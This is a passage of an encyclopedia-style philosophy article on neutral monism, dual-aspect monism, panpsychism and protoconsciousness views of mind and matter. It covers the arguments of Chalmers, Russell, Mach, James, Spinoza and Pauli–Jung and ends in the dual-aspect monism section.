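# Neutral Monism, Dual-Aspect Monism, Panpsychism and Protoconsciousness: Four Accounts of Mind and Matter

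## The mind–matter problem and the ideas these views share

The mind–matter problem, or mind–body problem, is the question of how conscious experience relates to the physical world. Neutral monism, dual-aspect monism, panpsychism and the protoconsciousness view are four answers to it. All four hold that mind and matter share one basis, and that physics describes it only partially. They disagree about what the basis is like in itself.

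Suppose a woman touches a hot stove. Her arm jerks back, nerves carry a signal from her hand to her brain, and certain neurons fire there. She also feels pain. A neuroscientist with good enough instruments could record the neurons and learn which pattern of firing goes with her reports of being burned, but the instruments would not detect the pain itself. Is the pain the same thing as the firing, something the firing produces, or something else?

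The pain is an instance of phenomenal consciousness, or experience, because there is something it is like to have it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2003) gives other examples in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, including seeing a vivid green, feeling a deep regret and thinking that one is late. People also use the word "consciousness" for abilities, such as telling stimuli apart, reporting one's inner states or controlling one's behaviour. Chalmers calls the problems of explaining these abilities the "easy problems", because we can solve them by finding a mechanism that produces the ability. The hard problem is to explain why any of this activity comes with experience.

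Physicalism, or materialism, is the view that everything, including the woman's pain, is ultimately physical. Dualists hold that experience is something beyond the physical and as basic as anything in physics. Idealists hold that matter is nothing more than an arrangement of mind.

In recent debate, philosophers often state these positions in terms of grounding. Fact A grounds fact B when B holds in virtue of A, and there could not be a world with A and without B. For example, facts about the particles in a billiard ball ground the fact that the ball is rolling, because the rolling is nothing beyond the arrangement and motion of the particles. In *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, Chalmers (2013) defines physicalism about consciousness as the claim that the truths of a completed physics wholly ground the truths about experience, and dualism as the denial of that claim. The word "wholly"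 excludes the view that pain depends on neurons together with some non-physical ingredient, which no physicalist accepts.

Velmans and Nagasawa (2012) argue in *Introduction to Monist Alternatives to Physicalism* that neuroscience would not settle the mind–matter problem by finding the exact brain event that goes with each experience, because correlation is not identity. Height correlates with weight, but they are different properties. If a pain were identical to the firing of certain neurons, everything true of one would be true of the other, and few if any properties of experiences look like properties of brain states. This objection shows that a correlation does not prove physicalism, but it does not refute physicalism, since things that look different can turn out to be one, as the morning star and the evening star are both Venus. Velmans and Nagasawa reply that the comparison with Venus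 fails because an outside observer has no direct access to the pain and so cannot compare it with the firing. Philosophers have therefore mostly argued about what a complete physical description would leave out.

### Zombies and Mary

A zombie, in philosophers' use of the word, is a creature identical to a human being molecule for molecule, with the same brain processes and the same behaviour, and with no experience at all. The woman's zombie twin touches the stove, pulls back her arm, cries out, and feels nothing. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist, or that they could exist under the actual laws of nature. The argument needs only the claim that they could have existed in some world or other. Let P stand for all the truths of a completed microphysics and Q for any truth about experience, such as the truth that the woman is in pain. In Chalmers's formulation the argument runs:

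1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Something is conceivable in this sense if reasoning alone does not rule it out, as with a mile-high unicycle. It is metaphysically possible if the world could have been that way, whatever the actual laws of nature are. Chalmers puts this as God being able to have made it so. The step from possibility to the falsity of physicalism depends on grounding. If P could hold without Q, then P does not guarantee Q and so does not ground it.

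The step from conceivability to possibility is the most criticized. Someone who knows no chemistry can apparently conceive of water that is not H2O, but if water is H2O, such water is impossible. Chalmers accepts that such counterexamples, from Saul Kripke and others, show that the principle that conceivability implies possibility must be refined, but he thinks the refined principle still supports the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that zombies are conceivable, and some hold that they are possible.

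The knowledge argument reaches the same conclusion by considering what a person could learn. In Frank Jackson's version, Mary is a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has never seen red. When she leaves and sees it, she learns what seeing red is like. She already knew all the physical facts, so the physical facts are not all the facts. Chalmers notes a forerunner in C. D. Broad, who argued in 1925 that even a "mathematical archangel" could not deduce the smell of ammonia from knowledge of its atoms. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian scientist who worked on the physiology of colour vision but had none himself, was close to a real-life Mary.

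Both arguments infer a gap in what exists from a gap in what one can know or conceive. A physicalist can deny the first gap or reject the inference. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and David Lewis deny the first gap. They hold that a physical duplicate without consciousness makes no sense on reflection, and that Mary gains at most a new ability, such as being able to recognise red. This requires consciousness to be nothing more than a set of functions, which Chalmers says most philosophers find too deflationary. Other physicalists grant that nobody could deduce pain from neurons but insist that the neurons necessitate it anyway. Chalmers objects that this necessity is brute, of a sort found nowhere else. Still others grant that the gap is deep but expect later science to close it. Chalmers opposes physicalism, and physicalists can accept the consequences he objects to, or see nothing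 wrong with them, without contradicting themselves.

### The causal argument

The strongest consideration on the physicalist side starts from the arm. The woman's arm jerked back, and on the face of it the pain had something to do with that. Chalmers sets out the argument in steps:

1. Experiences make a causal difference to physical events.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a full causal explanation in physical terms.
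3. If so, then anything else that makes a causal difference to physical events has its ground in the physical.
4. If experiences have their ground in the physical, physicalism is true.
5. So physicalism is true.

Causal closure is the widely held view that physical events always have sufficient physical causes. It implies that the neurons and muscles are enough to move the arm. If the pain also moves the arm, and the neurons do not ground the pain, then the movement has two independent causes, each sufficient by itself. That could happen once by accident, as when two marksmen hit a target in the same instant, but it would be absurd to suppose that it happens every time anyone acts on a feeling.

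The step from closure to grounding rules out only this kind of double causing, in which the two causes are independent. A billiard ball's movement can be explained by the ball that struck it or by the particles in that ball. These explanations do not compete, because the particles ground the ball. In the same way, a pain grounded in neurons could be a cause alongside them.

Dualists can respond in two ways, but both have problems. Epiphenomenalists deny that experiences have any physical effects. They must then treat it as a coincidence that people in pain also say they are in pain, since the pain had no part in producing the words. Interactionists deny closure and expect physicists to find gaps in physical explanations that the mind fills, which most physicists would reject. Some holders of the four views can reply instead that consciousness itself does the causing that physics describes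 from outside.

The zombie and Mary arguments suggest that physics leaves experience out, but the arm example suggests that experience could not affect anything if it were separate from physics.

### What "emergence" can mean

A common response is that consciousness "emerges" from the brain. Whether this takes a side in the dispute depends on what "emerges" means.

Weak emergence is compatible with physicalism. A feature of a whole emerges weakly when it is surprising given the rules that govern the parts, but someone patient enough could deduce it from the facts about the parts. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers 2002) gives the example of the glider, a pattern that travels across the grid in some cellular automata, which are programs whose cells switch on and off by a few simple rules. None of the rules is about gliders, but anyone who works through them will find gliders. Liquidity is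 a more familiar example. No single water molecule is liquid, but molecules that slide past one another without binding into a tight lattice make up a liquid, and this fully explains liquidity. *Realistic Monism* (Strawson 2006) uses liquidity as the standard for judging claims about the emergence of consciousness.

Strong emergence is the larger claim that nobody could deduce a feature from the facts about the parts, even in principle. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. In his view, a duplicate of the woman's brain would feel the same pain, but only because basic laws link brain states to experiences. A world with other laws might contain the brain without the pain. The linking laws would not follow from physics and would have to be added to it.

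Jessica Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, holds that weak and strong emergence are the only two forms that fit the cases people have in mind, and that the strong form is incompatible with physicalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, strong emergentists usually credit emergent features with new causal powers, which breaks causal closure. Chalmers, however, defines strong emergence only in terms of deduction, so his definition allows for a strongly emergent quality that has no effects.

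A feature of a whole is radically emergent if the whole's parts and their relations do not wholly ground it. Robert van Gulick, whose definition Strawson quotes in order to reject the idea, adds that even the laws governing the parts do not necessitate such a feature. Radical emergence differs from strong emergence in Chalmers's sense, which concerns what can be deduced rather than what grounds what. Suppose, as some physicalists hold, that neurons necessitate pain although nobody could deduce it. The pain is then strongly emergent by Chalmers's definition, but it is not radically emergent, because the neurons still ground it. The four views disagree largely over whether consciousness could emerge radically or whether something in the basis must already be suited to produce it.

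### What physics leaves unsaid

Chalmers has another argument against physicalism, which also suggests where such a basis might lie. He argues that physical accounts explain at most structure and function, and that explaining these does not explain experience. Structure and function here mean how things are arranged in space and time and what they do to one another. The premise about physics is older than this argument and does not depend on any view about the mind.

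In *The Analysis of Matter*, Bertrand Russell (1927) wrote that physics "reveals only certain mathematical characteristics" of matter. It does not describe the intrinsic nature of matter, which is what matter is in itself, apart from its relations to other things. For example, physics describes how a body with mass resists acceleration and attracts other masses, but if we ask what it is that resists and attracts, physics lists only further effects. The same is true of charge.

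The British astronomer Arthur Eddington (1928), in *The Nature of the Physical World*, reached a similar view from the practice of measurement. A physicist ends up with a schedule of pointer readings and a set of equations connecting them. Eddington imagines analysing the brain of a Mr. X and finding carbon in it, but never discovering what carbon really is, because "carbon" is a symbol defined through other symbols whose definitions lead back to it. He compares the relation between physics and the world to the relation between a bursar's accounts and the life of a college.

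Russell and Eddington filled the gap differently. Russell thought that matter is less material, and mind less mental, than people commonly suppose. Eddington concluded that "the stuff of the world is mind-stuff". He considered calling it "neutral stuff" but rejected the name because he thought the route through physics is circular, which leaves our own minds as our only access to its nature. The premise about physics evidently does not settle what the hidden nature is.

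The premise also needs careful wording, because roundness seems to belong to a ball in itself, and physics can describe round things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* gives Derk Pereboom's answer. A property is relatively intrinsic if it belongs to the thing itself but is grounded in relations, as a ball's roundness is grounded in the distances among its parts. It is absolutely intrinsic if no relations, either of the thing or of its parts, ground it. The premise is then that physics describes no absolutely intrinsic properties.

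Even if this is true, it does not follow that hidden natures exist. That requires the further claim that structure must be the structure of something, or that a tendency needs a basis, as a ball's tendency to roll has its basis in the ball's shape. Some philosophers of science, including James Ladyman, Don Ross and Alyssa Ney, do without this claim and take the world to consist only of structure or dispositions. Russell objected that things in such a world would "merely be each others' washing". Chalmers finds hidden natures coherent but calls the structuralist position respectable and grants that such natures may not exist. Neither side has a proof. The case for hidden natures rests largely on the intuition that a world of pure relations would contain nothing to be related.

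Other critics reject an earlier step in the argument. Wishon (2017), in *Panpsychism, Panprotopsychism, and Neutral Monism*, mentions philosophers who deny that physical theories are by their nature limited to structure, and others who hold that perception acquaints us directly with the full natures of ordinary objects. One could also accept hidden natures but doubt that they have anything to do with minds. A dualist, for example, might hold that something unknown underlies mass and that pain is separate from it. The core of what philosophers now call Russellian monism is the hypothesis that the nature underlying mass and charge also helps to make up consciousness. They call the underlying properties quiddities.

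On all four views, mind and matter could have a common source in what physics leaves undescribed. The table sorts the views by what they take that source to be. The categories overlap. For example, some neutral monists also count as protoconsciousness theorists, because they hold that the neutral elements make up consciousness without being conscious.

| View | Is the basis conscious? | Are mind and matter basic or derived? |
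|---|---|---|
| Neutral monism | No; in itself it is neither mental nor physical | Both are derived |
| Dual-aspect monism | It has a mental side; holders differ on whether it is mental in itself | Neither derives from the other; both are sides of one underlying reality |
| Panpsychism | Yes; at least some fundamental physical things have experiences | Both are basic, though human consciousness may derive from simpler experiences |
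| Protoconsciousness view | No, but it has properties that can together make up consciousness | Consciousness is derived; on most versions matter is basic, and its hidden nature includes those properties |

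## Neutral monism: mind and matter as arrangements of one neutral stuff

Neutral monists hold that minds and material things consist of the same basic elements, which are in themselves neither mental nor physical. According to *Neutral monism* (Griffin, 1998), mind and matter differ only in how their elements are arranged. The view is monist because all the elements are of one kind, though there can be any number of them.

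Suppose the woman who touched the stove now looks at a ripe tomato, and there is a red patch in the middle of her view. Neutral monists hold that the patch is a single item belonging to two groups, one of which is a mind and the other a physical thing. They count one thing where it seems natural to count two, the redness of the tomato, which is physical, and her seeing of it, which is mental.

Ernst Mach, William James and Bertrand Russell worked out the classic versions of neutral monism between 1886 and 1927. Of the three, only Russell used the name, which his teacher James Ward seems to have coined, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutral Monism* (2005). Spinoza, to whom some writers trace the view, was a dual-aspect monist because he started from one whole with two sides, whereas most neutral monists build mind and matter out of many small elements.

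### What "neutral" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, by Leopold Stubenberg and Donovan Wishon, lists five senses in which philosophers have called a basic item neutral.

| Sense | A basic item is neutral if | Why the red patch would be neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Neither View | it is in itself neither mental nor physical | In itself it is only red |
| Actual Constituent View | it is in fact part of both a mental and a physical thing | It is part of the woman's mind and part of the tomato |
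| Possible Constituent View | it could be part of both | It could be part of both, even if nobody ever looked |
| Law View | both psychological and physical laws apply to it | It dims with the lamp, and it reminds her of last summer |
| Both View | it is in itself both mental and physical | It has a mental nature and a physical nature of its own |

The Actual Constituent, Possible Constituent and Law Views leave open what the item is like in itself, so a materialist could accept any of them. On Gregory Landini's reading of Russell, for example, every basic event is physical, and it counts as neutral because it can be part of a mind as well as of a body. David Bostock relies on the Actual Constituent View and concludes that Russell's theory was never properly neutral or monistic. His conclusion is unsurprising on that definition, since Russell thought that most events never enter any mind.

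The Both View makes neutral monism hard to distinguish from related theories. If the patch's mental nature is an experience of its own, and every basic item has one, the result is panpsychism. If each item has a mental and a physical side, and neither reduces to the other, the result is dual-aspect monism. If "mental" and "physical" are two names for a single property, as in the claim that pain just is the firing of certain nerve fibres, the result is the identity theory, which is usually a form of physicalism.

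Mach, James and Russell all meant the Neither View, although they sometimes wrote as if they meant the Both View. Russell wrote that a patch of colour "may be both physical and psychical". The most sympathetic reading is that the patch belongs to both a physical group and a mental one, and that "physical" and "mental" apply only to the groups.

The Neither View has two weaknesses. If "physical" means "not mental", nothing can be neither mental nor physical, so a neutral monist needs to define the two words independently. The view also specifies only what the elements are not. The three classic authors tried to fill this gap with examples from experience, and much of the later criticism concerns those examples.

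### Mach: one colour, two lines of inquiry

In *The Analysis of Sensations* (1886), the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach, who had worked in both physics and psychology, proposed a standpoint that a scientist could keep when moving from one to the other. He analysed the world into what he called elements, such as colours, sounds, temperatures, pressures, spaces and times. A body, in his view, is a fairly stable complex of these elements. We can still recognise a table after taking away any one of its properties, and Mach thought this misleads philosophers into supposing that they could take away all of them and still have something left, an unknowable "thing-in-itself".

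Mach used letters for three complexes of elements. A B C stands for the bodies around us, K L M for the observer's own body, and a b c for memories, volitions and the like. Physicists study how A, B and C depend on one another. A white ball, for instance, turns yellow in front of a sodium lamp and red in front of a lithium lamp. But the ball also turns yellow if the observer takes santonin, a drug that tints vision. If the observer presses one eye to the side, two balls appear, and if the observer shuts both eyes, the ball disappears. So A, B and C also depend on K, L and M, and Mach calls them sensations only insofar as they do.

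The same holds for the tomato. If the woman changes the lamp, the red patch changes, and a physicist can study how the patch depends on the lamp. If she presses her eye, the patch doubles, and a psychologist can study how it depends on her eye. Both study the same colour and differ only in which dependence they follow.

Mach treats the self in the same way. "I have the sensation green" means that green occurs in a certain complex of other elements, including memories. When the person dies, the elements no longer occur together in that way, and only a practical unit has ceased to exist. He pictured the world as a viscous mass that holds together more firmly in some places, one of which is the self. This picture dated from a summer day in his youth, a few years after he read Kant, when he suddenly saw the world and himself as one connected mass of sensations.

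### James: the same experience in two contexts

The philosopher and psychologist William James set out his version in "Does 'Consciousness' Exist?" (1904), which Russell (1921) quotes at length in *The Analysis of Mind*. James thought that philosophers had started with a soul and refined it until only the bare fact that something is known was left. He called consciousness in this thin sense "the name of a nonentity". He accepted that people have thoughts but denied that thoughts are made of a special stuff. In his view, "consciousness" stands for the function that some portions of experience perform in knowing other portions.

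James called the one basic stuff "pure experience" and his position radical empiricism. Unlike Mach's separate elements, pure experience is a continuous flow, which people divide into thoughts and things for their own purposes. James thought that the split between thought and thing comes from adding context, whereas other philosophers supposed that subtracting the object from an experience would leave consciousness. He compared this to paint, which is something to sell in a shop but helps to make a picture when it is on a canvas with other paint around it.

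The red patch has two such contexts. In one, it comes after the woman feels hungry and walks into the kitchen, and before she thinks about lunch. In the other, it comes after the tomato has spent some weeks on a vine and two days on the table, and before the tomato goes soft. The patch is a state of mind as part of the first series and a property of the tomato as part of the second.

James sorted experiences into mental and physical by their effects. An imagined fire will not burn real sticks, and imagined water need not put out even an imagined fire. Russell thought this slightly wrong, because imagined things have effects too. A dream follows laws as much as a planet does, but different laws, since in a dream one can travel a long way in an instant.

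For James, to see a thing is to have the thing itself as part of one's experience. Thinking of something absent needs a further explanation, which he gave using the example of Harvard's Memorial Hall. Someone thinks of the Hall, follows a series of experiences that the thought sets going, and ends up standing in front of it. The thought was about the Hall because it led there. On this view, a thought that leads nowhere is empty or false. This explains how a thought can be about something without giving minds a special power of reference.

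### Russell: events and two ways of sorting them

Russell criticised neutral monism for years before he adopted it in 1918. Until then he had believed that seeing a colour involves a mental act directed at a colour that is not mental. The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong had analysed a thought of St Paul's Cathedral into an act of thinking, a content in the mind and the cathedral itself. By 1921 Russell had rejected the act as unnecessary, arguing that observation does not reveal it and that the grammar of "I think" misleads us into assuming it. He preferred an impersonal phrase such as "it thinks in me", in which "it" names no thinker, just as it names nothing when we talk about rain. Without the act, he concluded, the patch of colour and the seeing of it are identical.

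Russell then used photographs of stars to explain how one item can belong to both mind and matter. If there were a photographic plate at every point in space, each plate would record the appearances of many stars at one place. We could also collect the appearances of Sirius from all the plates. Russell proposed that Sirius is this collection. An "appearance" here is whatever happens at a place in connection with the star, so it does not need a viewer.

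The tomato, then, is the collection of its appearances throughout the kitchen. Russell called a collection of appearances of different things at one place a perspective, and the woman's perspective includes appearances of the tomato, the table and the window. The red patch belongs to both collections. When she shuts her eyes, only the appearances at her place change, so we say that the change is in her. When someone slices the tomato, nearly all its appearances change together, and physicists can treat the tomato as one thing. Because fog, spectacles and eyes distort appearances, Russell defined a piece of matter more strictly as the limiting set that its appearances approach as one gets closer to the object.

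This version was not wholly neutral by Russell's own standard. He used the Law View alongside the Neither View and held that only psychological laws govern mental images, such as the woman's memory of a tomato. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bertrand Russell* concludes from this that he adapted neutral monism to his purposes more than he adopted it. The problem is smaller on the Neither View, since Russell thought that images do not differ from sensations in themselves. He also suspected that the special laws of psychology might turn out to be laws of nervous tissue.

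In Russell's mature theory, set out in 1927 in *The Analysis of Matter* and *An Outline of Philosophy*, all the basic items are events, each occupying a small, finite region of space-time. Matter consists of groups of events, rather than being something that events happen to. Russell's method was logical construction, which replaces something we would have to infer with a structure of known things that can do the same job. He constructed instants of time in this way. Suppose the woman's breakfast lasts from 8:00 to 8:20, a radio programme from 8:10 to 8:40, and a shower of rain from 8:15 to 9:00. All three overlap between 8:15 and 8:20. As she adds further events that overlap every member of the group, the shared stretch narrows. When no event outside the group overlaps all its members, the group can serve as an instant, so we need not assume that durationless instants exist as well.

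The 1927 theory also moved the red patch, which Mach and James had made literally part of the tomato. The tomato looks different to people in different places, so if all these patches belong to it, it has conflicting colours. Edwin Holt, one of James's American followers, accepted that nature is "a seething chaos of contradiction". Russell instead put each patch in the brain of the person who sees it, at the end of a causal chain that begins at the tomato. The patch still belongs to two groups, but they are now the woman's mind and her brain. She knows this event's quality directly, while a neuroscientist describes the same event only by its structure. On this view, a surgeon who opened her skull would not see her red patch, because what the surgeon sees is an event in the surgeon's own brain.

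Mach had already rejected the idea that sensations are in the brain. He recalled hearing a serious discussion of how the perception of a large tree could fit into a small head, and he thought it showed that the idea was absurd. Russell accepted the oddity to avoid the contradictions, but he lost the direct contact with the world that had attracted James. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the old problem of how we know the external world then returns in full.

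### What makes a group a mind

If the elements are the same everywhere, something about their arrangement must make the woman's group of elements a mind. Having a perspective is not enough, since a photographic plate also collects the appearances of many things at one place. Extending the perspective through time, into what Russell called a biography, is not enough either.

Russell's further condition is that past events help to cause present ones in a distinctive way, which he called mnemic causation. A burnt child avoids the fire because of both the present fire and the past burn. Because the woman has eaten tomatoes before, the red patch leads to an image of the taste, an expectation that the skin will feel smooth, and perhaps the word "tomato". The other appearances of the tomato around the kitchen have no such effects. Russell did not think this condition gives a sharp boundary, because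 the nerves might really be what acquires the experience.

The traditional neutral monists explain awareness in the same terms. For them, the woman is an organised bundle of neutral events, and her awareness of the red patch consists in the patch having the right causal relations to other events in the bundle. These relations are sufficient for awareness, so no further subject does the looking. In Russell's 1921 version, a person is conscious of a sensation when it is followed by an image copying it and a belief that the image is a sign of something else, such as the belief "this occurred". The sensation alone is therefore not a case of consciousness, though it normally becomes an object of consciousness almost at once.

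Mach attributed the question of who has the sensations to a habit of referring every element to some unanalysed whole. To the objection that an experience without a definite subject is unthinkable, he replied that one could equally call a physical process unthinkable outside some environment, and that in both cases an investigator can set the surroundings aside at first. Galen Strawson and Chalmers deny that relations among non-conscious items could ever add up to experience. Chalmers directs this objection especially at panqualityism, the view that the items are sensory qualities such as redness.

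### The case for the view

Neutral monism is more economical than dualism because it posits only one kind of element and needs no self behind our experiences or matter behind its appearances. Idealism and materialism also posit only one basic kind, so this argument does not favour neutral monism over them. Russell also valued the economy because constructing tables and minds out of things we already know avoids the risk of wrongly inferring something unknown. This advantage depends on the constructions working, and he described his constructions of the table and of matter as first approximations.

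A better argument concerns causes. On a dualist account of the woman seeing the tomato, light reaches her eye, signals travel along her optic nerve, and then something of a completely different kind appears, the red patch in her experience. Russell considered this close to miraculous. If the light, the nerve signals and the red patch are all groups of neutral events, the whole chain involves causal relations of one kind. In Russell's 1927 version, the patch is also one of the events in the brain, so the patch and the neurons are not two independent causes of her saying "red".

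The argument from evidence was Russell's main concern in *The Analysis of Matter*. Physicists test their theories by looking, for example at a pointer on a dial. Yet the world they describe is so unlike what anyone sees that it is hard to understand how seeing could be evidence for it. Physics and physiology also give reasons to doubt that perception is accurate, and so weaken their own support. Russell responded by placing perceptions in the world that physics describes. The sight of the pointer is the last in a series of events, all of one kind, so it can be evidence for the earlier ones. This deals with the apparent difference in kind between the evidence and the world, but it does not show that any particular inference from one to the other is sound.

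Wishon adds that Russell imagined a future science more basic than physics and psychology, which he called "chrono-geography". It would describe events and their relations in space-time without first assuming that any series of events is a piece of matter or a mind.

Neutral monists can also treat redness as a real feature of nature without saying that electrons have experiences. This appeals to people who think only complex creatures are conscious but doubt that anyone could derive the look of red from facts about mass and charge.

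### Elements that do not come from experience

Mach, James and Russell all took their examples of elements from experience, which raises the suspicion that the elements are mental. Kenneth Sayre avoided this in *Cybernetics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1976) by proposing that reality ultimately consists of states of information, in the sense used in mathematical information theory. This is a stronger claim than saying that the theory can describe brains and physical processes. States of information are plausibly neutral, but they seem abstract, and it is not clear how the woman's red patch, or the tomato, could consist of them.

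Erik Banks (2014) kept Russell's events but explained them by natural powers, such as electromagnetism and the energy in neurons. On his account, the same neural energy can appear as an electrical discharge in a single neuron and as a sensation of blue in a large cluster of neurons. Banks thus connects the colour to the brain without assuming that single neurons feel anything.

This account has a logical problem. Banks says that the power is identical with both the discharge and the sensation. It follows that the discharge is the sensation, but he denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he might appeal to relative identity, the controversial idea that things can be the same in one respect and different in another. Banks also described his view as a kind of physicalism, and it is hard to see in what sense his events are neutral.

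### Are the elements really neutral?

The most common objection is that sensations and experiences are mental, whatever neutral monists call them. Critics from Lenin in 1909 to Chalmers in 1996 have made it. Neutral monists reply that we call a sensation mental because we think of it as a subject's act of sensing some object. Without the subject and the act, they argue, only the object remains, such as a red patch, and nothing about a red patch alone is mental. Mach and Russell add that most elements are not sensations and lie outside every mind.

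The reply depends on introspection. Russell once believed that he could observe a difference between a noise and his hearing of it, but later became convinced that he never had. If the same careful observer could reach both conclusions, introspection is poor evidence for either side.

Colours are also the easiest case for the reply, since a pain that nobody feels is much harder to imagine than redness that nobody sees. Mach argued that pain is a sensation like the others, because a touch can turn gradually into a pain. Russell treated pleasures and pains as characteristics of processes rather than ingredients of the mind. Neither proposal makes it much easier to think of the pain from the stove as neutral in itself.

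Wishon presents the worry as a dilemma. If the elements have the same qualities as our experiences, neutral monism seems to turn into idealism or panpsychism. If they have different qualities, it seems to turn into the protoconsciousness view. Some neutral monists could accept the second result, since the two views overlap. But James, who in 1890 had denied that small minds could add up to a larger one, seems to have become a panpsychist sometime after 1904.

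Others suspect that the view is physicalism under another name. Russell's later remarks encourage this, as when he wrote in 1958 that he would regard all events as physical, and that mental events differ only in how we come to know them. Whether this abandons neutral monism depends on what "physical" means. Neutral elements are physical if the word covers whatever makes up the things physicists study, but not if it covers only what physics describes, because physics doesn't describe the intrinsic qualities of events. A physicalist who accepts such qualities has given up the claim that physics could describe everything, and the remaining disagreement with the neutral monist may be largely verbal.

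### Minds, bodies and mistakes

Critics also complain that neutral monists abolish the things they set out to explain. Mach wrote that "the ego must be given up" and called both body and ego makeshifts. But he also described the ego as a group of elements that hold together more strongly than others, and such a group exists. Most contemporary neutral monists say that the elements ground minds and bodies, so the woman and the tomato are as real as a billiard ball made of particles, though neither is basic. Their account does eliminate both the self as a simple thing that has experiences and solid matter that persists beneath its properties.

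Wishon points out that neutral monism still needs two sets of constructions to succeed. Like panpsychists, neutral monists have to explain how simple ingredients add up to a mind like ours, but they also have to explain how the same ingredients, arranged differently, add up to a physical object such as a stone.

Illusions seem to be a problem for Mach and James in particular, because they identify what we perceive with part of the world. If a drunk man sees a pink rat, their view seems to imply that the rat exists. They answer that the pink patch exists but does not belong to the kind of group that makes up a rat. There is no furry body to touch and nothing for anyone else to see, and the man is wrong to expect them. Mach's example is a pencil that looks bent in water. It is crooked to the eye and straight to the hand and the ruler, and these are all facts. We go wrong only if we expect the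 usual combination in unusual conditions.

Russell describes a harder case, in which a friend mistook the noise of a bursting tyre for a pistol shot and insisted that he had seen the flash, though there was none. The friend was wrong about what he had just seen, as well as about what followed from it. Russell would say that habit and expectation had added to the sensation, and that only careful psychological work could separate the two. This is a reasonable explanation of the mistake, but it means that the elements are less obvious to us than Mach's lists of colours and sounds suggest. Theorists have to find them by analysis, and could get them wrong.

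### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Russell's claim in *The Analysis of Matter* that, apart from our own percepts, we know almost nothing about the physical world except its structure. Structure in this sense is purely logical. Two relations have the same structure if we can pair off the things they relate so that the first relation holds between two things exactly when the second holds between their partners. For example, "older than" among three sisters has the same structure as "north of" among three towns in a line from north to south.

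Newman pointed out that such knowledge is nearly empty. Suppose we know only that some relation *R* on the *n* events in the world has a certain structure *W*. Take any *n* objects, assign each to its own position in *W*, and say that one object bears *R* to another whenever *W* connects their positions. In ordinary logic a relation is a set of ordered pairs, so *R* exists. A spoon, the Moon and the number seven therefore have the same structure as the three sisters, under a relation we have made up. Any collection of the right size has structure *W* under some relation, so if we know only that the world has this structure, we know only how many events there are.

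Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman. He explained that he had not meant that we know only structure. He had assumed that our percepts stand in the same sort of space-time relations to events outside us as they do to one another. This restores the theory's content, because *R* is now a relation we are familiar with, such as one event's overlapping another, rather than just any relation.

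The correction does not undermine the idea that physics leaves the intrinsic nature of matter undescribed. Mach and James are unaffected because they never claimed that we know only structure. But Russell had embraced neutral monism partly to reduce the number of uncertain inferences, and his reply required another one, from the relations we find among our own percepts to the same relations among events that nobody perceives.

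## Dual-aspect monism: mind and matter as two sides of one reality

Dual-aspect monists hold that mind and matter are two sides of one underlying reality, neither of which reduces to the other. On this view, when a woman touches a hot stove, her pain and the firing of her neurons are two sides of one event. She knows the event by feeling it, whereas a neuroscientist has to measure it. Russell's 1927 theory sounds similar, but he built both minds and brains out of many small neutral events, while most dual-aspect monists start from a single whole and try to explain why it has two sides.

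### Spinoza's one substance

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza set out the classic version of dual-aspect monism in his *Ethics* (1677). He defined a substance as something that exists in itself and can be understood without reference to anything else. Descartes had counted minds and bodies as two kinds of substance, but Spinoza argued that there is only one substance, which he called God or Nature. A woman, a stove and a pain are all modes of this substance, meaning particular ways in which it exists.

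Spinoza defined an attribute as what the intellect perceives as constituting a substance's essence. He thought the one substance has infinitely many attributes, but that humans know only thought and extension (being spread out in space). A person's body is a mode conceived through extension, and her mind is the same mode conceived through thought. Spinoza's example is a circle in nature and the idea of that circle, which he calls one and the same thing.

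It follows that causes and effects come in the same order under both attributes. Under extension, hot metal damages the skin, nerves carry a signal, and the arm jerks back. Under thought, each of these events has a corresponding idea, and the ideas are linked in the same order. Spinoza derived this from his axiom that knowledge of an effect depends on knowledge of its cause. He also denied that the mind can move the body or that the body can make the mind think. The two series match without interacting because they are one series conceived in two ways.

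Spinoza accepted that every body has a corresponding idea and concluded that all individual things are animate to some degree, which brings him close to panpsychism. Interpreters disagree about his definition of an attribute because it mentions the intellect. Some think that attributes are only ways of regarding the substance, in which case the two sides seem to come from us. Others think that attributes really constitute the substance, but then it is hard to see why something with two such different essences is one thing. Later dual-aspect monists face the same choice.

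### The Pauli–Jung conjecture

The physicist Wolfgang Pauli and the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Gustav Jung developed another version in their letters and a joint 1952 book. Harald Atmanspacher, who works on physics and the philosophy of mind, calls it the Pauli–Jung conjecture. Pauli and Jung posited an underlying reality, which Jung called the *unus mundus* (one world), where the mental and the physical are not distinct. *Dual-Aspect Monism According to the Pauli-Jung Conjecture* (Atmanspacher, 2018) describes the mental and the physical as ways in which this reality becomes knowable.

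Pauli and Jung thought archetypes order both mind and matter. Jung had introduced archetypes as patterns in an unconscious that all people share. Pauli wanted to place them beyond the distinction between mind and matter. In a letter of 1948 he proposed that they appear in the mind as inner images and in the physical world as laws of nature, so that each law should have an inner counterpart.

Pauli and Jung also borrowed the idea of complementarity from quantum physics. Two descriptions are complementary if they exclude each other but we need both for a full account. The more precisely a physicist measures a particle's momentum, for example, the less precisely its position can be known. *Mind and Matter*, from the IGPP, a Freiburg institute that studies experiences people regard as paranormal, illustrates complementarity with the picture that looks like either a white vase or two black faces,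 but never both at once. Physicists can derive the limit on momentum and position from the mathematics of quantum theory, but nobody has derived a similar limit for mind and matter.

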